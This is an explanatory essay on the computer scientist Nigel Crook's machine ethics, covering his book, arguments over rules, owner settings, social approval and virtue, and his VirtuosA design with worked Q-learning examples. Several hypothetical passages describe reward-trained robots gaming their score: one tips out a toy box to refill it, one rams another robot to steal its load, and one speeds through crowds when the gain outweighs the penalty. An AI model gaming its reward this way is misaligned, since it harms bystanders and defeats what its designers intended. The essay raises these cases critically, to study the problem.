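# Nigel Crook on Virtue Ethics and Building Moral Machines

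## Nigel Crook, his book and the problem of machines with no sense of right and wrong

Nigel Crook is a British computer scientist and professor of AI and robotics at Oxford Brookes University. He works in machine ethics, which tries to make machines take account of right and wrong when they act. He thinks a machine that makes decisions about people needs some moral competence, and that this should come more from learned character than from programmed rules. He makes this argument for general readers in *Rise of the Moral Machine* (2022). In *The Anatomy of moral agency* (2021), he and Joseph Corneli, a colleague at Oxford Brookes, published a design for a robot that acquires virtue.

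### Career and institute

Crook grew up in a Roman Catholic family in Bolton and until he was about twenty planned to become a Carmelite monk, as he told Jo Duckles in *A Carmelite monk working in AI*. He studied computing and philosophy at Lancaster University instead. In 1985 he moved to Oxford Polytechnic, now Oxford Brookes, for a PhD on expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to particular cases. His research concerned the special care baby unit at a local hospital. OCTAI, a website hosted by the University of Oxford, says the PhD was on explainable intelligent machines, which can show how they reached their conclusions.

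He became a university lecturer, then resigned while studying for a diploma in biblical and theological studies at Wycliffe Hall, a theological college in Oxford. He planned to work in Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of the faith. The apologists he consulted told him he would do this best inside a university.

He returned through Companions, a European Union project he joined in 2008 as a research assistant at the University of Oxford. The project's animated avatar, Samuella, asked people about their day at work and responded to their mood. Crook recalls in *Is an AI worthy of personhood?* that she ran on thirteen hand-built software modules and could talk about roughly 100 work-related concepts. He helped the avatar classify what people said and handle interruptions. The project turned him towards AI that deals with ordinary people, and he later set up a cognitive robotics laboratory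 at Oxford Brookes, where his group found that people thought a robot more human and lifelike if it mimicked them. By November 2016 he was telling a Christian organisation, BMS World Mission, that robots would need "moral character", according to ReligionLink's *Nigel Crook*.

Crook also founded the university's Institute for Ethical AI, which formally launched in summer 2019, according to Oxford Brookes University's *Professor Nigel Crook*. Its staff tested AI systems for bias and robustness, advised organisations and built software for them, according to Oxford Brookes University's *The Institute for Ethical AI*. Most of the institute's work had little to do with moral robots. Its fields included law and hiring, and University Alliance's *The Institute for Ethical Artificial Intelligence at Oxford Brookes University* (2021) mentions £1.2 million of government money for an AI and data analysis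 project. In summer 2020, Crook and ten co-authors published *Recruitment AI has a Disability Problem* (Nugent, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), a guide for employers whose software screens disabled applicants.

OCTAI now lists him as Dean of Research and Innovation at Oxford Brookes and director of its Centre for AI, Culture and Society. He is also Scientist in Residence at Wycliffe Hall, according to OCCA's *Nigel Crook*. In July 2026 he debated AI and human nature with the theologian Brian Brock for Premier Unbelievable (2026).

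### Ethical machines, learning by reward and three theories of ethics

People use the phrase "ethical machine" in two senses, and much of the dispute over Crook's programme depends on the distinction between them. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, distinguish machines that behave acceptably, which they call ethically aligned, from machines with a capacity for ethical reasoning, which work out answers to moral problems. A cash machine that does not defraud its users is aligned without any reasoning, but a care robot may need to reason about whether another reminder to take pills would help a patient or intrude on them. Researchers in machine ethics, in the narrow sense, pursue ethical reasoning as a means to alignment. Crook's own term, "moral machine", covers any AI system or robot that can recognise and respond to the ethical consequences of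 its actions. His use of the term is unrelated to the well-known online survey about driverless cars with the same name. The field is still active. Scallan (2026), in *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, reported in December on a tutorial about formal ethical agents and robots.

Many machines acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward, a numerical score. For example, a household robot might earn a point for each toy it drops into a box. At first it moves more or less at random. When a toy happens to land in the box, the robot earns a point, and the training makes the moves that led there more likely. After enough rounds the robot tidies well. It may also learn that it earns more by tipping the box out and refilling it than by waiting for the children to make a mess, because the score does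 not distinguish this cheating from real tidying.

Philosophers usually sort theories of ethics into three families, which would reason differently about a shopper who gets ten pounds too much in change. Under a theory of duty, or deontology, she must return the money because it belongs to the shop, whatever the consequences. Under a theory of consequences, of which utilitarianism is the best known, she compares outcomes. The cashier may have to make up the shortfall, and she will hardly miss ten pounds. Virtue ethics, the family Crook builds on, starts from good character. An honest person returns the money, quite possibly before thinking of any of these arguments, because years of small honest acts have made her that way. A virtue is a stable, good disposition, such as honesty or kindness, that people acquire by practice and example.

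### The argument of *Rise of the Moral Machine*

Crook self-published the book, a 230-page paperback, on 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had used almost the same title for a talk the year before. BCS Oxfordshire's *Rise of the Moral Machines* (2021) advertised that talk with the question of whether machines could have a "moral compass".

Crook starts from the claim that decision-making algorithms are "morally naïve", meaning that they have no sense of right and wrong and cannot tell whether their decisions will help or hurt the people affected. He calls this the root cause of the ethical concerns over AI's potential harms. This is slightly weaker than saying that naïvety causes the harms themselves, but his proposed remedy, giving machines a capacity to perceive moral consequences, makes most sense if he means the stronger claim.

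Crook then names three drivers of moral machines, which he also set out in an article for the Christian broadcaster Premier shortly before the book came out. Robots are becoming more autonomous, and the more decisions people delegate to them, the more likely it is that some will matter morally. Robots are also moving into social settings such as care homes and schools, where they need to know what behaviour is acceptable around vulnerable people. And they are becoming more humanlike, so people expect them to know and follow social norms. In a passage quoted in a review from Entrepreneurial Leaders, Crook finds "an inevitability to the pursuit of evermore humanlike AI products" and believes that it is pushing society firmly towards moral machines.

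Crook's case for moral machines does not depend on superintelligence, because a robot acting unsupervised in a care home can do harm without being superhuman. In the Premier article he dismisses the singularity, the point at which machines become more intelligent than people, as "pure science fiction". One of his reasons is that self-learning systems master only one task. AlphaGo, he notes, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol but did not know that it was playing a game. That reason is weaker now, since Crook himself later described ChatGPT as able to converse about almost any topic.

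According to the Entrepreneurial Leaders review, Crook's book draws on the Christian principles that the inner life is the source of all moral behaviour, that a moral life is achievable only within the Kingdom of God, that God's law defines the quality of that life, and that it centres on a person's relationship first with God and then with others. Crook also takes from the Christian philosopher Dallas Willard an account of the self with six parts: choice, thought, feeling, the body, the social context and a soul that integrates the rest. Crook has said that Willard's clearly defined, functional description of the spirit appeals to him as a computer scientist. This is understandable, because if the soul does a job "very similar to an operating system", an engineer can try to build something that does a similar job.

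Crook also concludes from his theology that robots will always fall short of human-level moral agency, because he believes no algorithm will ever have the human spirit. An atheist could use Willard's list of parts without accepting this limit, and could test whether a robot based on the list behaves better. The limit depends on a belief about what human beings are, which no experiment with robots could establish.

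John Lennox, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford, and Sharon Dirckx, a speaker and former neuroscientist, both endorse the book. Dirckx praises its use of stories about possible futures. Both welcome its mixture of science and theology, as does the Entrepreneurial Leaders reviewer, who thinks such a voice is seldom heard on the subject. None of the three questions whether Crook's diagnosis is right or whether the outcome is inevitable.

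### Does moral naïvety explain the harm?

Many machines have no concept of right or wrong and do no particular harm. Cave and colleagues mention cash machines, factory robots and automated metro trains, which behave acceptably because people have constrained them with safety measures. A cash machine, for example, pays out only against a valid card and PIN, and only up to a limit. A complicated environment does not by itself mean that a machine needs a sense of right and wrong. A system might run a whole automated factory, but if the only moral concern is that machinery must stop when a person walks in, the designers can write that rule beforehand. Detecting the person may be hard, but that is a factual problem rather than a moral one. Moral reasoning also does not guarantee good conduct, since people are capable of it and still often behave badly.

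Cave and colleagues do accept a narrower case, which they call moral complexity, and it suits Crook's argument rather well. In such cases ethicists cannot state a fully specific rule, and the machine may meet an open-ended range of situations, so nobody can list the answers in advance. A patient's health may conflict with her freedom to refuse treatment, or a machine may have to balance the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing something serious. A system that managed every treatment decision in a hospital would face such problems all day, and people would reasonably want to hear its moral reasons before trusting it. Crook's care homes and schools look similar. Crook and Corneli give a hypothetical example of what can go wrong when robots work around others, in which a robot trained by reward to deliver building supplies learns to ram a second robot and take its load because this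 brings more reward. The diagnosis is therefore sound for robots among people, but it claims too much as a general account of why AI does harm.

Hiring software shows the difficulty. *Recruitment AI has a Disability Problem* (Nugent and Scott-Parker, 2022) describes systems that are sold as objective tools, although a growing body of research finds that they give inaccurate results and disadvantage marginalised groups. Such a system is naïve in Crook's sense. Yet the 2020 guide of the same name, which he co-wrote, gives employers questions to ask and treats unfair hiring as something for them, as buyers, to prevent.

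### Is the outcome inevitable?

Crook's three drivers are real trends, and ChatGPT has strengthened the third. They support the claim that if people keep handing morally weighty decisions to machines, those machines should be able to recognise what is at stake. Cave and colleagues similarly argue that there is a moral reason to pursue machine ethics if more autonomous systems are on the way. This is a reason to build such machines, but it doesn't show that anyone will, and firms routinely sell morally naïve products.

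There are other ways to respond to the same trends. A company can make its robot look less human, so that people expect less of it. A care home can keep a member of staff in charge of the decisions that matter. Societies can also refuse to delegate at all. Christian Today's *Can A Robot Sin?*, which reported Crook's 2016 lecture, also cites a report on drone warfare by several British churches that called the autonomous operation of weapons "a red line that should not be crossed". Such lines may well not hold under commercial and military pressure, and perhaps that is all Crook means by inevitability, but that would still be a prediction about what people will choose.

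### The people behind the machines

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk make the point about choice much more forcefully. In *Robot Rights?* (2020), which Crook and Corneli quote, they argue that AI is already having "a disastrous impact on socially and historically marginalized groups", that it runs on human labour, and that present systems are inseparable from the industry's profit-driven business models. They are arguing mainly against the idea that robots might deserve rights, but their objection also applies to moral machines. If the harm comes from what firms want and how they make money, giving the machine a conscience does not address the cause.

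Crook and Corneli present their paper as partly a response to Birhane, and they concede at the start that the ethics in ethical AI is inseparable from the ethics of the people, firms and governments who build and deploy it. They then suggest using their model, VirtuosA, to think about human institutions as well as robots. They see an algorithm that benefits a select few and harms people at the margins of society as rather like the robot that robs its neighbour, and they hope that simulations could be applied to bias and the exploitation of labour.

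This answers the critics about halfway. The concession is correct and gives them most of what they asked for. The rest is a promise, because Crook and Corneli report no such simulation and say that getting from computational philosophy to policy would take several further steps. Their comparison also leaves unclear who the robber is. A kinder program might help if the robber is the software, but if it is the company that profits from the biased software, then the company needs the better character, which is more or less what Birhane and van Dijk were saying. Crook's description of his research in The Global Academy's *Prof Nigel Crook PFHEA MIEEE* includes systems that operate consistently with "the values and brand of an organisation". A system designed to serve a brand would not protect customers when their interests conflict with the brand's.

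Still, the objection does not show that moral competence is useless. Even a well-meaning care home owner cannot foresee everything that will happen at night, when the robot may be the only one in the room. We can hold owners to account and also make robots more competent, as long as nobody offers competence as a substitute for accountability.

Cave and colleagues worry instead about what happens if the project succeeds. They think the potential benefits are large enough to justify trying, but they identify four risks. First, the machine may fail. It can reason from false information or flawed training examples, and an error that would be minor in one driver becomes serious when a manufacturer copies it into every car. Second, hackers or malicious designers may corrupt the machine, and one that is good at moral explanation could persuade people to accept conduct they ought to reject. Third,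 developers may create machines whose own welfare matters morally. Fourth, people who rely on moral machines may exercise less moral agency themselves.

Their remaining risk, that such machines will marginalise other systems of value, applies most directly to Crook. Lennox says in his endorsement that a robot's ethics will necessarily reflect its programmer's world view, and he commends Crook for being open about his own. Crook and Corneli list their reliance on "Western" notions as a clear limitation and point to possible parallels in Buddhist thought. This openness helps readers of the book more than it helps the residents of a care home, who may be of any faith or none and will live with virtues somebody else chose for the robot.

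## Choosing where a machine's ethics should come from: rules, owners, social approval or character

Programmers can write a robot's sense of right and wrong as rules, its owner can choose it, or the robot can learn it from the approval and disapproval of the people around it. Crook has written about all three, but since about 2019 he has preferred a fourth source, a good character that the robot acquires through practice.

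According to Entrepreneurial Leaders' *Frankenstein Revisited*, Crook's book distinguishes a top-down approach, in which engineers encode moral knowledge directly, from a bottom-up approach, in which the robot develops its moral capacity gradually through machine learning. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) also lists hybrids of the two. He notes that engineers have demonstrated very few machines of any kind that can reason about ethics, not least because they are hard to build.

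### Rules

An engineer can read rules, test them and show them to a regulator, and it is usually clear when a robot has broken one. Crook's case against relying on them goes back to 2016, when he and Matthias Rolf, a colleague at Oxford Brookes, considered robots that set themselves new goals. In *What if*, they imagine a household robot whose owner sends it out to fetch cash. Its designers built it for the home, so it must form goals that nobody gave it, such as crossing a road, getting through a crowd and queueing at the cash machine. It may also have no concept of possession, because at home it picks up whatever its owner wants. If the machine does not pay out, the robot might see nothing wrong in stealing the money.

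Rolf and Crook have three objections to simple rules for a robot that can form new goals. First, designers cannot write a rule for every situation in which it might form one, because they would have to predict all its goals beforehand, and a robot with fully predictable goals would not need to form new ones. Second, simple rules fail when every available action does some harm. "Do not harm anyone" does not help a robot that can protect one child only by putting another at risk. Third, as designers add rules to cover more cases, preventing conflicts between them becomes harder. For example, a care robot's rules to respect residents' wishes and keep them safe may conflict when a resident with poor balance asks for help getting outside on an icy morning.

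Rolf and Crook admit that no example could prove the objection about foresight, because anyone who can describe the example might also have written a rule for it. Designers can also write more general rules. "Do not take what belongs to someone else" covers banks, shops and neighbours' gardens without naming any of them, and a robot that had to check with its owner before doing anything unfamiliar would at least contact its owner from the bank.

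General rules need interpretation, though. The robot has to understand that the notes inside the machine belong to the bank and that the notes in the tray belong to its owner. A robot running on a current language model would know this, so a robot that steals out of ignorance is a less likely danger than it was in 2016. But a robot can know that something is theft and still do it if its training rewarded only results. Crook and Corneli raise a similar difficulty about harm. A designer can write "Do not cause harm" into a robot, but cannot realistically specify all the grey areas, such as whether it may hurt someone to prevent a worse injury.

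These arguments count against a complete rulebook, but much less against a short list of firm prohibitions, which could leave most everyday conduct to something else. Rolf and Crook raise another objection that applies to short lists too. Fixed rules may reflect the designers' ethical preferences more than those of the people who have to live with the robot, especially when it moves among groups whose customs the designers never considered.

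### Owners' preferences

The customer, rather than the designers, could choose a machine's ethics. A story in *Rise of the Moral Machine* opens with a couple, Mr and Mrs Morales, setting the "ethical alignment" of their car.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* describes a case invented by Jason Millar. A driverless car is approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child wanders into its path. The car can keep going and kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger, and there may be no time for anyone to override it. Millar argues by analogy with medical ethics that engineers should not make this decision for the person who buys the car, just as doctors should not make serious decisions for patients without their consent.

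The analogy only partly holds, because a patient who refuses an operation is deciding about her own body, while a couple who tell their car to protect its occupants are also deciding about somebody else's child. Technology and Society's *The Thorny Issue of Programming* cites research indicating that people are less likely to buy a car that puts the safety of others above that of its occupants. If every family set its car to put its occupants first, every family would be in more danger on foot. Owners' preferences suit matters that mainly concern the owner, such as whether a household robot may enter the bedroom, but they are a poor basis for how cars behave on public roads.

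The UK government is drafting principles that will determine whether a self-driving vehicle can go on public roads, rather than leaving the decision to buyers. It asked for views on them in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, there are ten draft principles, and the aim is for the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Because that standard describes a kind of person, it is closer to Crook's later thinking than to letting owners choose the settings.

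### What driverless-car dilemmas can test

Millar's tunnel is one of many variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Rolf, Crook and the roboticist Jochen Steil argued in *From social interaction to ethical AI* (2018) that the car in such cases should simply brake. People disagree about whose life a car should spare, but few would blame a car for stopping as fast as it could. Braking is not always the safest move, for example on ice or with a lorry close behind. Their answer is also a very simple rule, which suggests that rules work fairly well in emergencies that leave no time for anything else.

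In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports the company's account that the child suddenly stepped out from behind a tall SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo's modelling suggested that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Unlike the puzzles, this case did not require the car to choose between victims. The American road safety regulator planned to examine whether the car had been appropriately cautious in a school zone, which depends largely on how it was driving before the child appeared.

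Some researchers have nevertheless used dilemmas to check whether a machine is ethical. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that this is a mistake. His main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey about driverless cars that collected nearly 40 million responses. Participants saw accidents with two possible outcomes and picked the one they preferred. Around the world they tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. A month later some of the same researchers proposed a system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes. The survey data can then serve as a benchmark, on which a car scores higher the more closely its choices match the majority's.

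Such a score measures agreement with public opinion. LaCroix's more basic objection is that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so they can't be used to mark a machine's choices as right or wrong. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley but wrong to push someone in front of it, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Philosophers use the two cases to ask what explains the difference. Foot's explanation was that a duty not to harm usually outweighs a duty to help. Crook likewise describes the trolley problem as a way to show how classical approaches to moral thought differ. LaCroix fears that if the field accepts dilemmas as a standard test, a manufacturer could call its car ethical because the car's choices matched a poll.

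In the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Incorporating ethics into artificial intelligence*, Amitai and Oren Etzioni call it a grievous error to reason from extreme outlier scenarios. They also see little need to teach machines ethics, because people can make most of the ethical choices themselves. Crook could accept their point about outliers without accepting the rest, because he is concerned with robots in everyday contact with people.

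LaCroix accepts one reply, which is that a survey is the best measure available if there are no moral facts beyond what people accept. He asks only that researchers admit they are measuring acceptance. Rolf, Crook and Steil admit this. They want robots whose behaviour is acceptable to the people around them, and in 2018 they set aside the question of which ethical theory is correct.

### Social approval

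The idea behind this goes back to the 2016 paper, in which Rolf and Crook proposed a "social value system". The robot values each situation it might bring about according to the reward it expects to follow. Some of its motives concern only itself, such as avoiding pain and keeping itself running. Others are social, such as empathy, obedience and the need for acceptance. When the robot has no tasks left, it adopts the situation with the highest predicted value as its goal. For example, it might predict that a cake would make its owner happy and grateful, and start baking one. It evaluates instructions in the same way. Following an order to steal cash has some value as obedience, but the total should be low if the robot has learned that people shun thieves.

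This does avoid some of the problems with rules. People's reactions shape the robot's social motives over time, so it can learn unwritten customs its designers never thought of and keep learning when it moves somewhere new.

The 2018 roadmap is more explicit that the robot depends on people, since it needs company and loses it by behaving badly. Rolf, Crook and Steil did not think an ordinary reinforcement learner could manage this well, because it adds its rewards into a single sum, where enough small gains will cancel any harm.

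An invented example illustrates the flaw. Suppose a delivery robot scores +1 for each parcel it delivers and −10 for knocking somebody over. It would avoid collisions if they gained it nothing. But if speeding down a crowded corridor causes one collision and saves enough time for eleven extra deliveries, the net gain is 11 − 10 = +1, so a robot that maximises its score will speed. With a penalty of −1,000, it would do the same for 1,001 extra deliveries. The designer could set the penalty so high that no amount of work would outweigh it, but then even a tiny risk of a collision would outweigh a day's deliveries, and the robot might never leave its charging point.

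The roadmap's alternative is to give the robot needs that it can satisfy completely. Hunger works like this in people. After a large meal, more food is worth very little, and no amount of food makes up for loneliness. A robot that had met its need to deliver parcels would likewise gain nothing from delivering another, while its need for company would stay unmet until it had made amends with the person it knocked over.

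This rules out the worst trade-offs but not all of them, because the two needs still compete until the robot has made enough deliveries. A robot can also meet its need for company elsewhere, so one with ten contented friends may have little reason to care about a stranger in the corridor.

Another drawback of learning from lost company is that somebody has to suffer first. A robot can't learn from people's reactions to keep a stair gate closed until it has left one open and a toddler has fallen. The roadmap therefore treats language as essential, because people have to be able to warn the robot about a harm before it happens. A warning such as "Never leave the stair gate open" is a rule, so a robot that learns from social approval would still need rules, which it would get from the people it lives with. The roadmap is best read as a research plan, and its second half discusses experiments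 that could investigate this kind of learning.

A more serious difficulty is whose approval counts. Rolf and Crook describe a robot that notices its owner's annoyance at the neighbours' barking dog and silences the dog, perhaps by killing it. They present this as a misjudgement, but if the owner is secretly delighted and the robot never meets the neighbours, the social value system will record a success. LaCroix reports Hubert Etienne's related objection that social acceptability is a dangerous basis for machine ethics because it can differ from what is fair and right, and because opinions about dilemmas may be volatile. The philosopher John Harris has similarly criticised the "moral machinists" for treating a sample of public opinion as a moral licence.

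Rolf and Crook concede much of this. They accept that a robot that learns ethics socially could develop the same ethical flaws as people, and they cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. This example damages their proposal more than they acknowledge, because obedience is one of the motives they propose to build in. They suggest that people may have to tolerate human-like failings if robots ever reach human-like autonomy, though they say they are not arguing for building such robots. But a care home that would dismiss a nurse for going along with cruelty has no reason to tolerate it from a robot.

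### Character

Crook's interest in character seems to have taken shape soon after the roadmap. According to the Faraday Institute's *Can Machines Be Moral Agents?*, the notice for a seminar he gave in May 2019, he had realised over the previous six months that he could combine his theology with his AI work by developing robots with moral character. ReligionLink has him using that phrase in 2016, so the idea was not entirely new. By 2021 he was no longer neutral between ethical theories. Crook and Corneli call virtue ethics "foundational" among the theories used to build moral machines, and they give three reasons.

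The first is that conduct comes mostly from character. Much of the time people do not deliberate, and what they do by default, good or bad, comes from who they have become. A writer in Prospect, responding to the driverless-car survey, draws on Confucius and Aristotle for the similar view that people make better moral choices by cultivating attitudes and practices until their "knee jerk" reactions are the right ones. This fits the school-zone collision better than any theory about choosing victims, because a driver who habitually slows down near schools has done most of what a good driver should do before a child steps out.

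Their second reason is that repeated deliberation becomes part of a person's character. An honest shopper, for example, returns extra change without stopping to think. Crook and Corneli use a programming term for this, saying that ethical decisions become "compiled" into the person, whichever theory produced them.

Their third reason, probably the best of the three, is that character also filters the actions a person considers in the first place. Few people who walk into a bank for some cash consider robbing it. Rolf and Crook gave their household robot almost the same errand five years earlier. If a robot goes through every way of getting the money and rejects theft because of a rule or a low score, its safety depends on that rule or score being right. A mistake in the scoring matters less if the robot never considers theft.

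Others have reached similar conclusions from the way AI systems now learn. Love of All Wisdom's *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026) observes that these systems generalise from examples, as people do, so teaching one to act well is much like cultivating good character in a person. The post also quotes the AI company Anthropic as preferring to give its model understanding rather than a simplified set of rules. Stenseke's *How to build nice robots* (2025) also proposes a virtue-based framework for artificial morality.

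### Whether virtue can replace rules

Crook and Corneli's reasons support a more modest conclusion than the word "foundational" may suggest. Their claim that conduct flows from character is as true of a cruel person as of a kind one, so it does not establish which character is good. Their claim about deliberation presupposes something to deliberate with, which could well be a rule or a comparison of consequences. And a filter narrows the options without choosing among those that remain, as Crook and Corneli acknowledge when they allow that a person may then decide by "whatever ethical system" he or she chooses.

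They describe their model as configurable, meaning that a designer can realise any of the main types of ethical theory in it by giving some parts more weight than others. A mentor could tell the robot not to harm another robot, and the robot could begin by following this as a rule and later develop a fuller virtue. It could also learn to recognise signs of harm that the mentor points out, or weigh a particular act in its context. So in their design virtue supplements rules and partly grows out of them.

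Virtue could not easily do without them, because it faces versions of the same three objections. A habit formed at home may not suit a bank. When every option is bad, good character does not make one of them good. Virtues can also conflict. If a woman with dementia asks a care robot where her husband is, and he died years ago, honesty and kindness seem to call for different answers. Aristotle's solution was practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters most in a particular case, but building that ability into a machine is most of the problem engineers have to solve.

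Rules also have an advantage over habits because other people can check them. An inspector can read a rule against theft, but may find no trace of an option that a robot never considered. Habits that filter out options can also exclude the wrong ones. A robot with a strong habit of leaving other people's property alone might not think of breaking a car window to rescue a baby on a hot day, and a robot with bad habits might never think of the honest way to get the cash. A rule against stealing would be most useful for the robot with bad habits, because the rule would not depend on the robot having a good character.

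## Designing and training a robot to be kind: the VirtuosA model

VirtuosA, short for "virtuous algorithm", is Crook and Corneli's design for a robot that can lose a bad habit and form a good one. They took its parts from Dallas Willard's account of the self, matched them to areas of the brain and suggested software that could do similar jobs. They did not build or run it. Their paper describes the parts at a high level and gives one example, in which a robot on a construction site stops robbing another robot and starts helping it.

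### From Willard's six parts to software

Willard thought six things make up human nature. In Renovaré's *Goodness from the Depths of Our Beings*, a text drawn partly from his book *Renovation of the Heart*, he describes the will (which he also calls the heart or spirit) as the executive centre of a life, because it makes decisions for the whole person. He compares it to a chief executive whose organisation rarely does quite what she directs. Thought brings things to mind, and feeling inclines a person towards or away from them. The body acts on the world. The social context is where people first learn what good and bad mean, from parents, siblings and friends. The soul integrates the other five and gradually absorbs the will's choices, so that the person comes to respond well or badly without having to decide.

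| Part of the self | Brain area | Part of VirtuosA | Possible software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Lateral prefrontal cortex | Executive centre, which proposes goals and holds attention on them | Memory network and scoring function |
| Thought | Frontal lobe | Thought centre, which reasons about whatever has attention | Hand-written rules or past cases |
| Feeling | Amygdala and striatum | Emotion centre (immediate reward) and reward centre (long-term reward) | Reward prediction and Q-learning |
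| Body | No single area | Sensors, perceptual memory, working memory and controller | Stored readings and a shared workspace |
| Social context | Orbitofrontal cortex | Social attachment, which draws the robot towards particular others | Database of relationships |
| Soul | Caudate and putamen | Habit centre, plus the weights on all the parts | Neural networks |

The brain areas are the least precise part of the scheme, and Crook and Corneli call them tentative. The lateral prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex both lie within the frontal lobe, and the caudate and putamen make up most of the striatum, so parts that are separate in the software overlap in the brain. This matters little to an engineer, because the software would run the same without the brain column.

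Willard might have objected more strongly. In Christianity Today's *The Good Question* (2002), he wrote that the soul is non-physical and that the brain belongs to the bodily side of a person. He compared the soul to a computer system that runs an entire business, but added that only God can repair it. Crook and Corneli borrow Willard's account of what the soul does and leave aside his view of what it is, which is consistent with Crook's belief that no algorithm has a spirit. The account they borrow may also be less clear than Crook finds it. In *Tweaking Dallas Willard's Ontology of the Human Person* (2015), a philosopher who calls Willard a mentor agrees with most of his model but finds his conception of the person "puzzling, hard to specify precisely" and apparently contradictory in places.

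### One cycle of working memory

The parts of VirtuosA communicate through working memory, a shared store of what Crook and Corneli call ideas. An idea is either an action or a goal, meaning a state of the world the robot could bring about. For example, if the robot passes a neighbour that has broken down, the executive centre might put forward the goal of getting it working again.

The emotion centre labels this goal as positive or negative, according to the immediate reward it predicts. The reward centre adds an estimate of the longer-term reward. The goal's level of activation depends on the weight of the part that proposed it. A part's weight is its influence over what the robot attends to.

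An idea's activation then decays each cycle unless some part holds attention on it, which raises the activation in proportion to that part's weight. When no part is holding attention, attention passes to the idea with the highest activation. The habit centre responds to whatever has attention by adding the thoughts and actions that have usually followed it. The thought centre may add reasoning, and the executive centre can start an action.

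Crook and Corneli give no formula for how the two reward values affect activation. They say only that the emotion and reward centres help the executive centre select actions. Whoever built the robot would have to decide how this works. The decision matters because a robot whose attention simply followed expected reward would be an ordinary reward-maximiser, despite its additional components.

In this design, a weak-willed robot is one whose executive centre has a low weight. In an example with numbers invented for this report, the habit centre has proposed a theft with an activation of 0.8, and an idea without attention keeps 80% of its activation each cycle. The executive centre proposes a kind act and holds attention on it. The kind idea starts at 0.3 and gains 0.3 per cycle in a strong-willed robot, while in a weak-willed one it starts at 0.1 and gains 0.1 per cycle.

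| Cycle | Theft | Kind act, strong will | Kind act, weak will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The kind idea overtakes the theft in activation in the second cycle if the robot's will is strong, but not until the fourth if it is weak. A distraction in the third cycle would therefore send only the weak-willed robot back to stealing, because its theft idea would still have the higher activation when the executive centre stopped intervening.

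### Three phases on a construction site

The construction site is a nine-by-nine grid. Supplies appear at a pickup point, and the learning robot, R1, has to carry them to its own delivery point. Crook and Corneli model R1's training on apprenticeship and on the disciples of a rabbi, who stay with him, become like him and do what he does.

R1 begins with no knowledge of its job. A mentor robot, M, which a person may be controlling remotely, shows it how to collect and deliver supplies. R1's attachment to M is weak at first, but grows as R1 gets small rewards whenever it happens to be next to M and larger ones from the deliveries it learns to make by copying M. The habit centre learns both the goal of being near M and the moves that achieve it, and following M becomes one of R1's first habits.

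M then leaves, and R1 continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, sometimes repeating actions that were rewarded before and sometimes trying new ones. A second robot, R2, has started carrying supplies on the site, from the same pickup point to a different delivery point. R1 discovers that if it bumps into R2 when R2 is loaded, R2 stops moving for a while, and R1 can take the load and deliver it as its own. While R2 is stopped, R1 also has no competition for the next supplies. When R2 recovers, R1 robs it again, and stealing becomes a habit.

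The collision itself earns nothing, so R1 has to learn its value from what follows. Crook and Corneli suggest Q-learning for this, in which the robot keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward to expect from each action *a* in each situation *s*. After every step it corrects the estimate by a rule that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, write as:

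Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the robot has received, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the situation it has reached. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α controls how large each correction is. The first theft mainly raises the estimate for the last step, the delivery. As R1 repeats the theft, the estimates for earlier steps rise one by one, back to the step of bumping into R2.

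An example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, shows why theft is worth more than honest delivery. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. At the outset, an honest delivery that takes 12 steps is worth 10 × 0.9¹² ≈ 2.8, while a theft that takes 4 steps is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6. With a weaker discount, using a factor of 0.99, the honest delivery is worth 8.9 and the theft 9.6, so theft is still worth slightly more.

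In the third phase, M returns just after R1 has robbed R2 again. R1 follows M out of attachment and sees it collect supplies, repair R2 and hand it the supplies. R2 delivers them and gets its reward. R1 imagines doing what M did, which in VirtuosA means setting it as a goal for similar occasions. The more often R1 watches, the more reward its emotion and reward centres assign to the results of M's actions, and the stronger its attachment to R2 becomes, while its plans for theft decay. R1 still steals out of habit at first, but M's repeated example can eventually replace that habit, and sooner if R1's executive centre has a high weight.

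Helping R2 earns R1 no delivery reward, so M's example has to outweigh what R1 would gain by stealing. If helping took 12 steps in the invented example, R1's regard for M and R2 would have to be worth about 23 at the end, more than twice the value of a delivery, for helping to be worth as much to R1 as the theft.

### Would the training work?

The second phase has the strongest experimental support. Leibo and colleagues, whom Crook and Corneli cite, trained pairs of simulated players to collect apples. Each player could fire a beam, and two hits removed its rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earned no reward, yet players became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time. These differences appeared early and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often players fired, they almost always fired more.

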